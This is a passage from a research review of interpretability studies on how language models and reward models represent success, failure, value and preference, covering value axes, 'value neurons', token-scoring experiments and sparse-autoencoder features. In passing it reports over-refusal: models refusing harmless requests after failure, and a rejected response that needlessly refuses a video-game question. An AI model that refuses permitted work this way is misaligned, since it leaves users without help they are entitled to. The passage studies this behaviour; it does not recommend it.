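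A single vector can also combine things that a network can separate. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* argues that the welfare axis mixes a model's record of whether it is succeeding with its unhealthy reactions to failure, such as refusing harmless requests. A model needs the record to notice its mistakes, but it doesn't need the reactions.

The post proposes an experiment to test whether the model's reactions to failure can be separated from its record of failure. Researchers would train a model on synthetic documents that present failure as something to learn from, then use the punishment vector to steer both this model and one without that training. If the model trained this way refused and backtracked less but could still detect when it was failing, the two would be at least partly separable.

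A network could have a signed axis for success and failure that feeds into several kinds of behavior, and training could change each behavior separately. That wouldn't be a division between good and bad. In a reward model, the corresponding distinction would be between detecting an error and deciding how many points to take off for it.

### A zero point between good and bad experiences

The maze's neutral tile provided a zero point between reward and punishment. Ordinary conversations don't have one, so researchers have to find the boundary between good and bad another way. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) looked for it in the behavior of language models, which again were not reward models.

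The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of experiences, such as helping someone write a medical school acceptance letter or helping someone fabricate an insurance claim. They then fitted a score to each experience to explain the choices. They also asked models to rate their own state and measured the sentiment of the models' responses. These measures agreed more closely in larger models.

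The Center for AI Safety reports a zero point on this scale, with good experiences above it and bad ones below. The table shows some of the scores.

| Type of interaction | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Writing good news | +1.09 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Legal and compliance tasks | +0.13 |
| Handling nonsensical input | −0.04 |
| Writing bad news | −0.12 |
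| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User attempting a jailbreak (trying to make the model break its rules) | −1.63 |

Like the Bradley-Terry loss, choices between pairs can't establish a zero point by themselves. That takes other evidence, such as whether a model would rather have an experience than have it end. The researchers gave models a stop button and found that its use was related to the wellbeing scores, and that models tried to end bad experiences. This makes the zero point more meaningful than an arbitrary midpoint.

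Even if a reward model inherited this boundary from its language model, the boundary might not separate good answers from bad ones. Conversations with a user in crisis score −1.34, but a reward model should still give an excellent reply to that user a high score.

The Center for AI Safety also searched for inputs that models strongly prefer, which it calls euphorics. The search used only the models' choices, but the inputs it found also changed the models' self-reports and the sentiment of their responses. This suggests that choices, self-reports and sentiment share a common cause. The maze vectors' effects on several behaviors similarly suggest one.

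It doesn't show whether that cause is one signed quantity or the difference between two. A score fitted to choices has one dimension, so legal tasks and nonsensical input, which both score close to zero, could each have both strong good and strong bad aspects, or neither. Asking models to rate the good and bad sides of an experience separately, as psychologists do with mixed attitudes, would be more informative.

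There is some evidence that the Center for AI Safety's scores correspond to something in the activations. *The Poison Is the Medicine*, an account of experiments on home hardware, used pleasant and unpleasant prompts to estimate a valence direction in each of eight open models. The average position of each type of interaction along these directions had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the scores. Any sentiment direction might correlate fairly well with them, because good news and crises are worded so differently.

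The same project trained a small Qwen model on about 200 examples of calm replies, almost all to distressing prompts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the model's ratings of its own wellbeing after distressing inputs rose from 1.4 to 3.4. Its ratings after pleasant inputs stayed at 7, the top of the scale, and couldn't have risen. The ratings could therefore have changed this way whether training weakened a separate channel for bad or shifted a single axis upwards.

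## Estimates of success inside language models

Han and colleagues' maze axis separated correct answers from incorrect ones, so it may partly estimate whether the model is succeeding. Two other studies from 2026 looked for such an estimate directly, also in language models rather than reward models. They used the reinforcement learning concept of value, which is the reward an agent can expect from its current situation onward. For a model partway through a mathematics problem, this is roughly its chance of reaching the right answer.

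A network with an internal signal that its own proof is going wrong has much of what it needs to detect errors in someone else's, so a reward model might reuse that signal.

### An axis from a guessing game

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, built their axis from a guessing game. The player rewrites a paragraph to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash or mentioning a musical instrument, and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 of these conversations in the style of Qwen3-8B, which let them choose when the player discovered the rule. They then recorded Qwen3-8B's activations on these conversations.

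The axis is computed from the first paragraph the player writes after discovering the rule. Suppose the rule is to include a dash, and the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The axis is the average activation over the tokens after the dash minus the average over the tokens before it, averaged across conversations. Value should rise at the dash because the player has earned its +1.

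On 25 new rules, a random token from after the rule was satisfied scored higher on the axis than a random token from before that point more than 95% of the time (AUROC above 0.95). Token position could explain part of this result, since the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph.

Tests on other tasks are better evidence. After Qwen attempted problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the researchers asked it whether its answer was correct. The activations were further along the axis for "yes" than for "no", and the order reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect. Solutions in which the model backtracked, using phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck", had lower values on average, even at the same distance into the solution. The value dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. Steering towards high value made backtracking rarer, and steering towards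 low value made it more common.

The axis reflects coding style as well as correctness. Jiang and colleagues compared 225 correct Python solutions with altered versions. The axis separated the correct solutions more clearly from versions with single-letter variable names than from versions with logical bugs, although short names don't stop a program from working. A reward model that relied on this axis could give a correct program a lower score because of its style.

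Low value also differs from disapproval. Among real requests to chatbots, "is Taiwan China?" had one of the lowest values, but so did a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. Requests to extract a specific figure from a text had some of the highest. Jiang and colleagues interpret the value as the model's confidence that it can do what the user wants.

### Preferred and avoided words

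The researchers next tested whether learning from preferences changes these values. They used direct preference optimisation to train 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick a target word from a list of four or five. After training, the copies chose their target word 88% of the time, up from 27%. To measure value, the researchers put each word on the list into the model's response in turn and recorded how far along the axis the activations were at that word. The target word ranked highest in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The axis seems to capture only part of what the copies learned, because they chose the target word far more often than it ranked highest.

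The researchers also trained ten models to avoid a word by swapping the preferred and rejected responses. The avoided word then ranked lowest in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%. This rise of 5.4 percentage points is much smaller than the 15.2-point rise for preferred words.

Separate channels could produce such a gap. Learning to prefer a word would raise a success signal, which the value axis measures, while learning to avoid one would mainly raise a failure signal, which the axis could miss. The training loss treats preferred and rejected responses symmetrically, so the gap, if real, probably comes from the network.

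But the results aren't directly comparable. Ten models is a small sample, and the effect varied from word to word. For six of the 50 preferred words, the share of trials in which the word ranked highest didn't rise. In another analysis, ten randomly chosen models from the group of 50 showed an average rise of 11.8 points instead of 15.2.

The researchers also chose the avoided words differently, taking the ten that the original model already ranked highest. A word could therefore fall a long way, from first to fourth out of five, without ranking lowest. But this may not explain much of the gap, because before training these words ranked lowest about as often as expected by chance, so they can't have started far ahead.

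An experiment with code fits a signed axis a little better. When Jiang and colleagues told models to name functions and variables with a word they had been trained to prefer, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did when steered towards high value. Using a word they had been trained to avoid had the opposite effect, producing longer programs with more comments. A success signal with no failure signal could also produce this, if the avoided words had some value before training and the training lowered it.

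The gap is at most a weak hint of asymmetry. A fairer experiment would teach models to prefer and to avoid the same words, then measure how far each word moved along the axis instead of how often it ranked first or last.

### What a single contrast misses

Even that experiment couldn't reveal a separate failure channel, because the axis comes from text in which the player succeeds. Suppose a model has a success signal S and a failure signal F, neither of which can go below zero. Both are 0 before the dash, and after it S is 1 and F is still 0, so subtracting the "before" average from the "after" average gives a vector that contains only S. The table compares this vector with one that a researcher could make by subtracting failures from successes.

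| State | S, F | Position on "after minus before" | Position on "success minus failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decided yet | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure | 0, 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Partial success with an error | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the "after minus before" vector, failure looks the same as nothing having happened. On the other vector, failure is opposite success, as it would be on a signed axis, but partial success with an error looks as if nothing had happened. A single contrast gives one direction, and projecting a text onto it gives one number, which isn't enough to describe two channels that can vary independently.

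Steering with the same vector doesn't show whether failure has a separate signal. Subtracting the value axis made Qwen doubt its work, but a model halfway through a problem usually has some confidence that the subtraction could reduce. Lowering a success signal could therefore cause backtracking without any failure signal.

Many attempts in the 300 conversations earned −1, so the existing text could help test for separate channels. Researchers could average Qwen's activations just after a −1 and just after a +1, then subtract the average activation before any feedback from both. The two resulting vectors would be nearly opposite if Qwen used a signed axis, and closer to a right angle if it used independent channels. The text before any feedback would have to be a fair neutral baseline, which was also the difficulty with the receipt emoji in the maze.

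Jiang and colleagues tried one other contrast, which gave a "boundary axis" that behaved differently from the value axis. They subtracted the activations for the paragraph in which the player first satisfied the rule, before any positive feedback, from those for the next paragraph. After preference training, preferred words ranked highest on the boundary axis more often, even when they appeared in the user's message, whereas on the value axis they did so only in the model's own response. Steering an option in the user's message along the boundary axis made the original model choose it more often (44.1% of the time instead of 37.7%), while steering it along the value axis didn't.

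Jiang and colleagues suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is, while the value axis represents the model's confidence in what it is doing. A reward model reads text it didn't write, so the boundary axis is a better candidate for what it might inherit. But the boundary axis was derived from two paragraphs in which the player succeeds, so it too could miss a failure channel.

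### Value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) asked in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* how many of a model's activations carry information about value. They trained a probe, a small network that predicts something from another network's activations. Their probe had one layer of rectified units and output a single number.

The probe was trained with temporal-difference learning. At the end of each answer, training pulled the probe's prediction towards 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. At every earlier token, training pulled the prediction towards the probe's prediction at the next token. Information about the outcome spread backwards through the answer until the probe could estimate the chance of success before the model had written anything.

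Xu and colleagues then pruned the probe's inputs, each of which is one entry in the list of activations at a given layer. They added up the absolute weights from each input to the probe's rectified units and removed the inputs with the smallest totals. In several early layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe predicted success about as well from fewer than 1% of the inputs as from all of them. They call the remaining inputs "value neurons".

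One experiment tested whether the model needs these coordinates by setting the top 1% (about 36 of 3,584) to zero in a single layer of a smaller Qwen model, separately for each of layers 2 to 5. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 75.2% to 20.3% on average, compared with 74.6% when the same number of random coordinates were set to zero. Removing the most important coordinates of a probe trained to predict the next token instead of success did not lower accuracy (76.4%).

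Removing these coordinates in layer 5 reduced accuracy to 1.2%, so the model clearly depends on them, but perhaps not because they represent value. Losing an estimate of success might make a model stop too early or continue with a bad approach, but it seems unlikely to prevent nearly every correct answer. A more natural explanation is that the removal damaged the model's processing more broadly.

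A few unusually large activations could cause such damage. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports that many language models have last-layer coordinates with extreme values for most inputs, and that these coordinates help the models predict common words. The probe's training could favour large coordinates wherever they occur, because the size of each update to a weight is proportional to the activation that weight multiplies.

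Xu and colleagues tested four known kinds of outlier in layer 2. Accuracy on MATH500 fell to 65.8% at worst when they removed one of these kinds, and to 37.0% when they removed the layer's value neurons, so the outliers don't account for the whole effect. Still, the researchers list large activations as an unresolved confound, and they say they haven't established how stable the probe is when the model generates different answers. They credit an independent replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results.

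The value neurons appear to predate reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues trained probes on the original Qwen model and on two versions trained with reinforcement learning. About 16 of the 36 coordinates in the original model's top 1% were also in the top 1% of each trained version, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

### Gains and losses

A correct answer to a mathematics problem counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the chance of failure is always 1 minus the chance of success, and a separate failure channel would add no information. Right-or-wrong tasks are therefore a poor test for two channels, unlike ordinary replies, which can have both merits and faults. A method that uses a single direction predicted the model's accuracy on MATH500 questions about as well as the value neurons did (rank correlations of 0.46 and 0.47), which is consistent with expected success being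 a single quantity.

Changes in the chance of success can be positive or negative, so they offer a better test. Xu and colleagues divided answers into paragraphs and estimated the model's chance of success at the end of each paragraph by having it finish the answer several times from there. A rise from 20% to 70% over a paragraph gives a prediction error of about +0.5, and a fall from 90% to 30% gives an error of about −0.6. They trained another probe to predict these errors and pruned it in the same way. They named the remaining coordinates "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal reward prediction errors, but say the analogy concerns their role and doesn't establish a biological correspondence.

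One of these, coordinate 1,517 in layer 5, peaked when the model found a key step in a problem and dipped when it made a mistake. It showed the same pattern on a different set of mathematics problems. A coordinate that responded only to gains should have stayed flat during the mistakes, so this one looks signed, though a few selected examples can't show how the other coordinates behave.

The overall results are also weaker than the examples. The researchers used only paragraphs with errors larger than 0.3 in either direction. Of the four cutoffs they tried, this one gave the highest rank correlation between the predicted and estimated errors, 0.281 averaged over all layers of the smaller Qwen model.

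Xu and colleagues didn't test whether any coordinates respond only to gains or only to losses, and their method would not distinguish such coordinates from ones that track the signed prediction error. Suppose prediction errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A coordinate that equals the error when it is positive and 0 otherwise would still correlate at 0.89 with the error. The probe could also subtract a loss-only coordinate from a gain-only one and predict the signed error perfectly. A high correlation for the whole probe is therefore compatible with both separate gain and loss coordinates and signed ones.

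Researchers could run the missing test by measuring each coordinate's response to gains and to losses separately, on answers they hadn't used to select it. A signed coordinate would have a similar slope for both, while a gain-only coordinate would have a slope near zero for losses.

Finding many one-sided coordinates would be more surprising here than in a brain, because these coordinates, unlike firing rates, can go negative. Researchers could run the same test on a reward model by adding a response's paragraphs one at a time and measuring how the score changes. Because a paragraph can add both a merit and a fault, they could also check whether the gain and loss coordinates are ever active together.

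## Scoring every word in the vocabulary with ten reward models

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

Limiting answers to one token makes it feasible to score every possible answer, which nobody could do for paragraphs. The models built on Llama 3 have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Many of these tokens are useless as answers, such as word fragments, pieces of code and blank spaces. The ten models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, came from five developers, and ranked well on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the same responses as people.

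### The two ends of a ranking

In the smallest model, built on Gemma, the highest-scoring answers were mostly versions of "love", "wonder", "hope" and "joy". They also included "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own. The lowest-scoring answers were slurs, profanities, and words for murder and sexual violence.

This model gave "LOVE" about 4.6 and its lowest-ranked tokens about −9.6. The zero point is arbitrary, so these scores are more useful when compared with the average, which was −5.3 over the tokens that the Llama and Gemma vocabularies share. "LOVE" was about seven standard deviations above this average, while the lowest tokens were only about three below it.

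Scores were more spread out at the top than at the bottom in all ten models, though one model's distribution was nearly symmetric. This asymmetry is weak evidence for separate channels. Few tokens are good answers to any given question, so a reward model with a single signed axis would also give most tokens low scores and a few much higher ones.

Christian and colleagues used a list of words that experts had rated from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). For each model, they fitted separate lines relating sentiment to reward for the positive and negative words. The line for positive words was steeper in eight of the ten models, and the average difference was statistically significant (t(9) = 2.6, p < 0.05). The reward therefore changed more between mildly and very positive words than between mildly and very negative ones. When the question asked for the "best" thing instead of the "greatest",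 nine models showed the same pattern.

The evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests because the test treats the ten models as independent cases. Three came from one developer and three from another, and all ten were built on Llama or Gemma.

The reward models also agreed with human rankings more closely among the highest-ranked items than among the lowest-ranked. The human rankings came from the website EloEverything, which has combined 1.8 million choices between pairs of items into a ranking of about 7,500 items. The reward models agreed with this ranking only moderately overall (an average rank correlation of 0.29). The correlation was 0.19 among the 100 items people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest. The site's users aren't a representative sample, so some of this disagreement may be specific to them.

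### Asking for the worst thing

The results for Christian and colleagues' next question, "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?", count against a natural explanation for the steeper positive line. In that explanation, reward models have separate channels for pleasant and unpleasant content, and the pleasant channel has a higher gain, so it changes the score more for the same change in sentiment.

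Negative words now received higher scores, as they should. The asymmetry also flipped, so the line was steeper on average for negative words than for positive ones. The average difference was significant, but only five of the ten models showed it, so the flip is less consistent than the original asymmetry.

The table shows, with made-up scores, why the flip matters. When the question asks for the greatest thing, each point of sentiment changes the score by 2 among positive words and by 1 among negative words. The last two columns show what could happen when the question asks for the worst thing.

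| Sentiment of the word | Greatest thing | Worst thing, if gain depends on the word | Worst thing, if gain depends on fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 8 | −8 | −4 |
| +2 | 4 | −4 | −2 |
| −2 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| −4 | −4 | 4 | 8 |

If the pleasant channel always had the higher gain, the positive words would still be further apart than the negative ones (4 points compared with 2). Christian and colleagues found that the negative words were further apart, as in the last column. In that column, the score depends on how well the word fits the question, and differences among fitting answers affect the score more than differences among unfitting ones.

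The flip also makes it unlikely that the word list caused the asymmetry. The step from 2 to 4 on the list might represent a bigger change in feeling than the step from −2 to −4, which would make the positive line steeper. But it would do so for both questions.

These results are evidence against a fixed difference in gain between pleasant and unpleasant content, but not against one between approval and disapproval of answers. "Cancer" is an unpleasant word but a good answer to the second question. A reward model could have an approval channel for good answers and a disapproval channel for bad ones, with a permanently higher gain for approval. "Cancer" would then use the disapproval channel for the first question and the approval channel for the second, and the asymmetry would flip as observed.

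Other evidence confirms that a response's fit to the question strongly affects its score. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) paired responses with the wrong prompts. This lowered scores by more than three standard deviations on average in three of the models that Christian and colleagues studied. Across the models tested in *Poolwise*, the effect of matching a response to its own prompt was 4 to 18 times as large as the effect of the response itself. However, most of these mismatches were much cruder than answering "love" when asked for the worst thing.

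People's choices show a similar reversal. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, asked people to pick either the best or the worst of four products. When the products were more appealing overall, people picked the best faster and the worst more slowly. In brain scans, activity in regions associated with value followed both how well the products fitted the goal and how appealing they were overall, whichever goal people had.

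A reward model could likewise have both kinds of signal. The linear sentiment direction found in language models might still represent "cancer" as negative while another part of the network represents it as a good answer. Researchers could test this by projecting a reward model's activations onto a sentiment direction and checking whether the values change with the question.

Christian and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry might come partly from asking human raters which response is better instead of which is worse. People's preferences sometimes depend on which way the question is asked. They may choose a vacation with many attractions and many drawbacks over a plainer one, yet also pick it when asked which to cancel. But the Bradley-Terry loss uses only which response won, so the wording can affect the reward model only if it changes how raters rank the responses.

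### Answers that score low on both questions

Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder". The reward therefore doesn't simply measure sentiment and reverse its sign for the question about the worst thing. If it did, the best answers to one question would be the worst answers to the other.

Adding and subtracting a token's two scores separates these patterns. The difference between its "best" and "worst" scores runs from words like "happiness" to words like "war". The sum runs from noncommittal answers like "subjective" to slurs, sexual terms and pieces of code, so it seems to measure whether a token is an acceptable answer at all.

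Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models may represent value in more than one dimension, but this doesn't require separate channels for approval and disapproval. A network could use several features to evaluate whether an answer is acceptable and fits the question, then combine them on one signed axis. Stray code would score very low on that axis for both questions.

Words for some identity groups, including ordinary words for Black people, gay people and Jews, also scored low on both questions. On the EloEverything items, people ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

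The low scores on both questions look more like a penalty for mentioning these groups than a sign that the models treated them as bad things, since bad things should score well as answers to "worst thing ever". Christian and colleagues suspect that such words are overrepresented among the unsafe or rejected responses in preference data. A penalty would make sense for the "worst thing ever" question, where naming a group is offensive, but it seems to remain when the question is positive.

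We would expect this if a particular feature, such as the mention of a certain group, had a negative weight regardless of context, so it fits the "no general code" arrangement. But a general disapproval signal could produce the same scores if training had made it respond to these words.

### Similar models with different values

The developer of the small Gemma-based model also made a 3-billion-parameter model from Llama. This model ranked "freedom" first, and "opportunity" and "discovery" also ranked high. Its lowest-ranked tokens were mostly pieces of code but included words for gay people. Christian and colleagues think the lowest-ranked tokens show signs of training for harmlessness in the Gemma-based model and for helpfulness in the Llama-based one.

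So even reward models from the same developer can give their lowest scores to different words. If the models have a general signal for bad, different words must activate it most strongly in each. Or each model may have its own set of specific faults with large negative weights.

Part of the difference comes from the original language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten reward models on 27 questions about the best thing and 27 about the worst. For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. Both differences reversed for the negative questions, so the effect of framing isn't limited to sentiment or to one pair of questions.

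The researchers found the same differences in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models assigned to these words, even before chat training. They then trained new reward models from both families on the same preference data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the families narrowed early in training but never closed. With a different dataset, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it.

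This supports the idea that a reward model could inherit a sentiment axis, or separate channels, from its language model. But it shows only that preferences carry over, not how either network represents them.

The broad penalty for unacceptable answers may come mainly from preference training. Christian and colleagues added together the log-probabilities that Gemma language models gave each token as an answer to the two questions. Taboo words didn't collect at the bottom of these totals the way they had with the reward scores. But language models give low probability to any unlikely word, which could hide a similar pattern.

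### Longer answers

Reward models normally judge whole responses, so single words are unusual inputs. To find high- and low-scoring longer answers, Christian and colleagues started with a string of tokens and repeatedly swapped some of them to raise or lower the score. Unlike scoring the whole vocabulary, this search can miss the best and worst answers.

The results for the small Gemma-based model were broadly similar. Strings with "life" or "love" scored well on questions about the greatest thing, and code scored badly on questions about either the greatest or the worst thing. Answers that called the question subjective scored well on both, especially on questions about the worst thing. Christian and colleagues suggest that these answers may have scored well because of a general avoidance of negative sentiment. They didn't test whether the difference in slopes, or its reversal, also occurs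 in longer answers.

The top-scoring answers to the "worst thing" question generally scored lower than those to the positive questions. Comparing those scores directly is risky, because the Bradley-Terry loss allows a different constant to be added to the scores for each prompt. That constant doesn't affect the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to the same question. For three-token answers, the gap was 22.0 points for the "greatest thing" question and 17.1 for the "worst thing" question.

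A penalty on negative sentiment could also explain the smaller gap. A model might give "regret" credit for answering the question but still lower its score because the word is unpleasant. Sentiment would then have a fixed effect on top of the effect of fit, but the evidence comes from a few searches in one model.

### One bent scale or two channels

All these experiments read the scores, not the activations that produced them. Suppose f measures how well an answer fits the question, with positive values for good answers and negative values for bad ones. A reward model with a single bent scale could use

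score = 2f if f is positive  
score = f if f is negative

A model with two channels could use a rectified pair, with twice as much weight on the good half:

g = max(f, 0)  
d = max(−f, 0)  
score = 2g − d

For any given answer, the two models give the same score. Both have a steeper slope for good answers, and in both the asymmetry flips when the question changes which words are good answers.

Single words are also a poor test of whether good and bad signals suppress each other, because few words have both a clear merit and a clear fault.

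## Sparse features found inside reward models

Distinguishing a single nonlinear scale from two separate channels requires examining a reward model's activations. Several groups have done this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and listed "positive" and "negative" features. These lists alone don't show that there are two channels, because sorting features by their effect on the score always produces two lists. What the features respond to and how they relate to one another are more useful evidence.

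### How researchers find a feature's contribution

To apply an SAE to a reward model, researchers run the model on many texts, save its activations at one layer, and train the SAE on them. For each feature, the researchers or a chatbot then describe what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. An SAE made for the language model that the reward model was built from can also work. *SteerRM* (2026) reduces a reward model's biases using existing SAEs for a Llama language model, each with 131,072 features.

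If the SAE rebuilds the activations that the reward head reads, the score splits into one term per feature. *reward-lens* gives the formula:

r ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + constant

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and w is the head's weight vector. A feature with w · dᵢ = 0.2 and a strength of 3 adds 0.6 to the score. If w · dᵢ is negative, the feature lowers the score whenever it is active.

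The formula is less reliable at earlier layers because later layers can amplify a feature, cancel it or not use it. Researchers can instead subtract fᵢdᵢ from the activations to remove the feature, run the remaining layers and measure how much the score changes.

Weights and interventions can give very different estimates of how much part of a reward model affects its score. *reward-lens* compared the two methods in two trained reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, using whole blocks of the network instead of SAE features. For one pair of responses in Skywork, a block in the last layer had the largest weight-based contribution to the score difference, 5.60 points, but replacing its output with its output for the rejected response had almost no effect. Doing the same to a block in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points. Over three pairs, the rank correlation between the two measures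 averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. Three pairs is a small sample, but it is enough to doubt that a feature's weight at a middle layer reliably indicates its effect.

Removing tens of thousands of features one at a time is slow, so researchers may use gradients to choose a few hundred to remove. By 2024 they had done this with a preference model (another name for a reward model) of about 7 billion parameters. Removing features that responded to "I don't know", repeated text or web addresses raised its scores, while removing those that responded to thanks or to "You're right" lowered them. Web addresses and thanks are different subjects rather than opposites. The researchers compared the angles of some features on the same subject, but did not compare features that raised scores with features that lowered them in this way.

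### Calculations, advice and crime

Zhang and colleagues built the SAE into the reward model, which let them calculate each feature's contribution to the reward exactly. They passed activations from the first half of a Llama 3 language model through the SAE and put a linear head directly on the features. Each feature's contribution is its strength times its weight, because no later layers alter it. They trained the head and the layers below the SAE on about 80,000 comparisons, keeping the SAE itself fixed. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of agreement with preferred answers, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork reward model based on Llama.

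The table shows some of the features, with GPT-4o's descriptions of them.

| What the feature responds to | Weight in the head (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| Guidance and support | +3.60 |
| Violence and crime | −5.76 |
| Derogatory and offensive language | −8.28 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |
| Risk-taking and its consequences | −8.85 |

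Each of these features has its own subject. The positive ones mostly concern help and reasoning, and the negative ones concern harm. None of the published examples responds to a mistake in a calculation or to useless advice. The closest to a matched pair are "ethical considerations" and "harmful actions". One example text for the first warns people never to ask for sensitive information by email, and one for the second describes services that steal credit card details. If the model had one general axis, we might expect the SAE to find one feature that is active on good responses of every kind and another that is active on bad ones. Two general channels would produce something similar.

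The list suggests that there is no general code, and that the head instead adds up particular merits and subtracts particular faults. But it covers only about ten of the model's 65,536 features, which Zhang and colleagues chose as clear examples. A shared axis might also show up only when researchers average many features. Zhang and colleagues call the features "approximately orthogonal", meaning nearly at right angles, but report neither the angles nor how often good and bad features are active together.

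To test how far one feature's influence reaches, the researchers picked the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight in the head. Scores rose for preferred answers to safety prompts and barely changed for everything else. A general approval feature would have affected good answers on other subjects too, so the model has at least one feature specific to safety, which is what the researchers were looking for. The test doesn't rule out a general feature elsewhere.

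### Features about harm with a positive sign

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined more conventional reward models, which they built from Llama language models with 1 and 3 billion parameters using about 102,000 safety-related comparisons. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from three quarters of the way through each reward model.

To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activity over all the preferred responses (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), then computed

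s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If a feature's activity adds up to 300 on preferred responses and 100 on rejected ones, and C is 100, then s is 0.4. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest scores of either sign for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32.

Features with positive scores included refusing to give illegal guidance, protecting personal data and avoiding stereotypes, while features with negative scores included insults and cybercrime. The two groups are closer to opposites than the features Zhang and colleagues found, because a model could answer the same request by refusing to help with a crime or by explaining how to commit it.

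However, the signs don't always match the descriptions. The top-ranked feature has a score of +0.59, which means it is more active on preferred responses. Yet GPT-4o described it as representing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Refusals often mention the harmful subject, so this feature may respond to such subjects whether the response promotes or rejects them. Another feature is on the negative list even though human annotators described it as avoiding violence and encouraging respect. In one of its examples, a user asks how to perform a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The preferred response gives tips, and the rejected one refuses because the request is supposedly unsafe.

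A reward model should reward caution when someone wants to commit fraud and penalize it when someone wants to play a game. A feature that detects only caution can't do both with one fixed weight, so the model has to combine it with information about the request. It might compute a general judgment of the response, or use more specific features, such as "needless refusal".

The score s also describes the data more than the reward model, because it doesn't use the head or measure what happens when a feature changes. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of changing one feature, which responds to refusals and to text discouraging violence and hate speech. Multiplying its activity by five raised the scores of preferred responses by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety comparisons, but by only 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat comparisons.

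Safety and general quality also changed separately when the researchers corrupted the training data. They used the 32 features to find the comparisons that most strongly taught safe behaviour, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 5% of the data, and retrained the smaller model. Its accuracy on safety comparisons fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on chat comparisons rose slightly, from 89.4% to 91.3%. This could easily happen in a network with no general code, but it could also happen in one with a general signal for good, if training changed only which responses to dangerous requests activated that signal.

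Shi and colleagues also used UMAP to map the features' decoder directions in two dimensions, and safe and unsafe features formed separate clusters. UMAP is designed to keep neighbouring points together but doesn't preserve angles, so separate clusters could appear whether the two sets of directions were opposite or at right angles. The researchers didn't report the angles or count how often safe and unsafe features were active together.

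### A reward model made from 256 directions

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) left the language model unchanged and trained only a small reward head. They used ready-made SAEs for Gemma and Llama to find the 128 features that were active more often on preferred responses and the 128 that were active more often on rejected ones. They then projected the model's activations onto these features' 256 directions and trained the head on the results, using only about 1,000 comparisons per task.

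With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the head picked the preferred response 94.4% of the time on a safety dataset and 93.6% of the time on a test of truthfulness. Randomly chosen directions did nearly as well, at 93.0% and 90.7%. Most of the relevant information is therefore available from almost any 256 measurements of the activations, which the head can combine as needed. The accuracy of the two lists together is not evidence that the language model already contains separate sets of good and bad directions.

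Liu and colleagues describe four of the top features for the truthfulness task, which respond to concluding statements, to negation or disagreement, to joking, and to wrong or untrue remarks. The feature for wrong or untrue remarks is closer to a general signal for error than any feature Zhang and colleagues describe, but it may still respond mainly to people calling something wrong, and not to mistakes that nobody has pointed out. As in the other studies, Liu and colleagues don't report the angles between the two groups of directions or how often the two groups are active together.

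### Good reasoning or a finished answer

A feature's description can be misleading even when the feature separates good responses from bad ones. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems from reinforcement learning. They trained an SAE on the activations of a Llama language model, not a reward model, as it processed these attempts.

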